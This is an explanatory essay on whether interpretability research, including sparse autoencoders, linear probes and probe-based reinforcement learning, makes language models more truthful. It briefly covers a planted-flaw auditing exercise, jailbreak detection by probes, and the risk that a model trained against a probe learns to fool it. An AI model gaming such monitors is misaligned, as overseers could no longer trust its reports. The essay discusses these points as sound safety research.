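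## Whether interpretability research makes systems more truthful

Interpretability researchers hope that the numbers a model computes before it replies will show whether it learned the answer in training. A model may invent a birthday for an obscure person and state it as confidently as a famous person's real one, but its internal state may differ in the two cases. If so, a developer could catch an invented date before the user sees it, or train the model to stop inventing dates.

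### Amodei's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known argument for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would find most of a model's faults, including a tendency to lie. Developers would scan a model, retrain it, and scan it again to check whether the faults remain. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei himself is more cautious and bets that dependable diagnosis of very advanced models will arrive within five to ten years.

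Most of the essay is about deception and misuse. Amodei discusses mistakes when he explains why AI is not used in many financial and safety-critical settings, where a few errors could do great harm and nobody can fully set limits on a model's behavior. He thinks interpretability could help set those limits. Knowing where a model is likely to fail would help a bank even if the model failed just as often.

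Amodei admits that a gap remains between theory and practical value. Anthropic found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and he suspects that even a small model has a billion or more. A complete list alone would not make a model safer. His main practical evidence is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools, but this doesn't show that they needed the tools.

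### The money behind it

From 2017 to 2021, before chatbots became popular, the US defence research agency DARPA funded AI systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as an analyst deciding whether to trust an image classifier. Its Explainable AI programme tested whether explanations helped people understand a system and rely on it appropriately, which is a different aim from making the system's statements true.

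In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but did not specify a funding amount. The closest match since then is AI Forge, an NSF and DARPA plan that was still at the request-for-information stage as of June 2026.

Private investors have moved faster. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $7 million in its first round and $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic joined the second round, and Amodei called interpretability research "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That is about 20 times the $7 million a year that the NSF's computing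 directorate would spend on interpretability if its earlier share still held.

The investment in Goodfire is poor evidence that interpretability improves factuality, because the company has other ways to make money. For example, it studies biological models and says it has found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. For a foundation, the investment mainly raises the question of whether a grant would pay for work that companies would do anyway.

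### How a model represents names it doesn't know

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that models detect gaps in their own knowledge. It studied two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

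The researchers then examined the model's internal state at the last piece of each name. That state is a long list of numbers, x, which is hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild x approximately as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, each a is the strength of that pattern in this case, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so only a few patterns are active at once. The researchers looked for patterns that were active on many unknown names and few known ones, or the reverse. The best ones worked for all four kinds of name and were in the model's middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and another on the correct versions.

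The researchers tested whether the model used these patterns by artificially strengthening them. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model decline to answer nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the pattern, the model declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern also weakened the parts of the model that look back at a name to retrieve facts about it, which suggests how the pattern works.

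The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. For example, it can recognise both Wout Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk and still name the wrong scorer. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for patterns that predicted wrong answers directly. The best one, in an earlier small Gemma model, gave a randomly chosen error a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer 73% of the time (an AUC of 0.73, where chance is 0.5). The experiments therefore do more to explain why some models decline to answer than to show how to catch most errors.

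### Catching invented details as the model writes

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for false names, dates and citations. The researchers had models write long answers on subjects such as law and biology. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers then used these labels to train a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the current word belongs to a false detail. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state and converts it into a probability. This takes almost no extra computation, so a warning can appear while the model is still writing.

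They also trained a stronger probe with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable numbers to the model itself. This can change what the model writes, so they used a penalty that kept the changes small.

The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they differ. It relies on the same idea as Kalai and colleagues' consistency check. Token entropy is simpler and measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions. The table gives AUC scores, except in the third column.

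| Method | Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | False details caught in long answers, with 10% of true ones flagged | Short trivia answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Short trivia answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The probes did much better than the other methods on long answers. They had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, while semantic entropy used none. But the gap was even wider on medical questions the probes had not trained on, where the linear probe scored 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.60 on the larger model. On short answers from the smaller model, token entropy, which doesn't require looking inside the model, beat the linear probe.

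The warnings become less useful as the model makes fewer errors. Suppose an answer contains 50 details, ten of them false. At the rates in the table, the LoRA probe would flag about seven of the false details and four of the true ones, so most warnings would be right. If a better model made only two errors in 50, the same probe would flag one or two of them and about five true details, so most warnings would be false alarms. To keep most warnings correct, the detector would have to improve along with the models.

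The labels also contain mistakes. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 details. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Many errors also connect real things wrongly, as the van Dijk answer does. The labels covered some of these errors, but the method was not designed for them.

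Obeso and colleagues also used the LoRA probe to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain on SimpleQA. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers, which they consider impractical. The result would look better under a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers. Suppose the model began with 22% of all questions right and 58% wrong. Losing half the correct answers would leave 11%. Since the remaining answers were more accurate on average, the wrong ones must have fallen by more than half, to below 29%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score would rise from −0.36 to above −0.18.

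The probes also worked on text written by other models, with AUC scores usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. So an outside group could use an open model to check the output of a closed one, which would partly solve the problem of access. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, probably because a small model lacks the knowledge to check it. The leading commercial models would be the hardest to monitor this way.

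### Training with internal signals

Goodfire went further and used probes to train a model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemma 3 12B and a version of Obeso and colleagues' question set. The method has four steps.

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The model reviews each suspicious claim and chooses to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
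3. Further probes estimate whether the withdrawal or correction resolves the error.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these estimates as rewards.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, which Goodfire's funding announcement describes as halving hallucinations. Of every 100 false claims the original model made, training alone eliminated 10. The system also inserted corrections into answers as the model wrote them, which removed 13 false claims directly and prevented another 35 by making the model more careful in the rest of the answer. A company that used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a reduction of only 10%.

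Adding the probes and corrections to the model without reinforcement learning cut false claims by roughly 31%, about half of the total benefit. The full system also generated 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to pick one, which increases the computation needed for every answer.

The improvement did not come mainly from making fewer claims. The original model made 63.6 factual claims per answer, while the trained model made 63.4 without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, a drop of 7%. The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, although it fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, the test of college subjects.

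The probes missed 44% of the trained model's false claims. Of the 56% they caught, the system corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%. It therefore resolved about 32% of all the false claims.

Cost is the best argument for the method. The reward probes cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same responses with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they reduce the need for an outside checker but don't remove it. The higher figure is only an estimate, so it doesn't show whether a model trained directly on Gemini's judgements would have been more truthful.

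Selecting responses with the probes also worked better than having the model grade its own attempts. With 256 attempts to choose from, the responses selected by the probes resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often. This supports the idea that a model's internal state contains information about its errors that its own grades don't reflect.

A model trained against a probe may learn to fool the probe instead of telling the truth. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model as it read the trained model's responses, so the trained model could earn a higher reward only by changing its text. They found that this worked, but warn that longer training might change the result. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it makes could have inflated the measured improvement.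 The researchers checked samples by hand, but an outside group should repeat the test with a different grader, especially since Goodfire sells this technology.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, the tool that Ferrando and colleagues had used. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the tool was useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The test included new "jailbreaks", phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards.

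A simple linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single pattern from a sparse autoencoder was enough, and a combination of about 20 worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's state instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information. The patterns helped the team find misleading quirks in its data, though simpler methods might have found them too.

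Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple alternatives could match several apparent benefits of sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that early results often looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when they tried harder to find a good alternative. Funders should expect the same with other new methods, because researchers usually put more work into their own method than into the one they compare it with.

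The DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and later moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, a change described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now prefers tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that need no access to a model's internals, such as changing the prompt. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the reasons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. According to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

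These results count against autoencoders more than against reading a model's internal state, since the linear probes that beat them also read that state. The results also concern harmful requests, which are a different problem from false statements. They still weaken the case for funding work to map a model's concepts in the hope of making models more truthful. Neither the detector for false details nor the Goodfire training method needed such a map.

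### Whether understanding is worth funding for its own sake

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its immediate uses. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and a funder who demanded results within ten years might have turned them down. Goodfire likewise says that interpretability would not exist as a field without basic research.

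Recent work on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, gives this view some support. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, the basic units of the network. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, reported that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. One neuron that had seemed to respond arbitrarily to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to pointed objects in general. If most neurons in modern models can also be interpreted this way, the DeepMind team may have given up on mapping them too early. Nanda replied that understanding individual neurons would not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can have other effects in combination. It is also unclear whether the approach works on much larger models.

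The argument from Newton and Darwin is a good reason for a national science agency to support some interpretability research without asking for quick results. It is less useful to a foundation that wants fewer false statements, because it applies equally to any basic research, and the famous examples leave out the theories that led nowhere. Interpretability may also be valuable for other reasons, such as detecting deception or explaining why a mortgage application was refused, without making ordinary answers more accurate.

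### What a grant can buy now

A small grant can pay for a working detector for an open model and for labelled data that others can reuse. Ferrando et al. and Obeso et al. both worked partly through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. Obeso et al. released their data publicly, and Goodfire, a company with far more money than the grantees, built its training method on an earlier version of their question set. Supporters of public and philanthropic funding hope for this kind of reuse.

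The labelled data may be the most valuable part of this research, because labels cost much more to produce than probes. The existing sets need better labels, more examples of false connections between real things, and answers from current models, which make fewer mistakes than the models in these studies. Commercial developers may have little reason to publish such data.

A grant could also fund tests of whether probes reduce the work of fact-checking. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more resource-intensive checker when a probe's result is uncertain. In the earlier example of 50 details with ten errors, a system that searched the web only for the 11 flagged details would do about a fifth of the work of checking all 50, but would miss about three errors. That trade-off might be acceptable for a news summary but not for a prescription.

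A grant for interpretability research is unlikely to make a leading commercial model more truthful directly, because the developer controls the model's training and can ignore the findings. There is also no good evidence yet that probes of a model's internals beat the best methods that don't use them, such as rewarding the model for abstaining. Schmidt Sciences already requires tools in its interpretability pilot to outperform methods that don't use a model's internals. For factuality, a fair comparison would give each method the same compute and labelled data, count errors and abstentions separately, and use a grader that played no part in the training.
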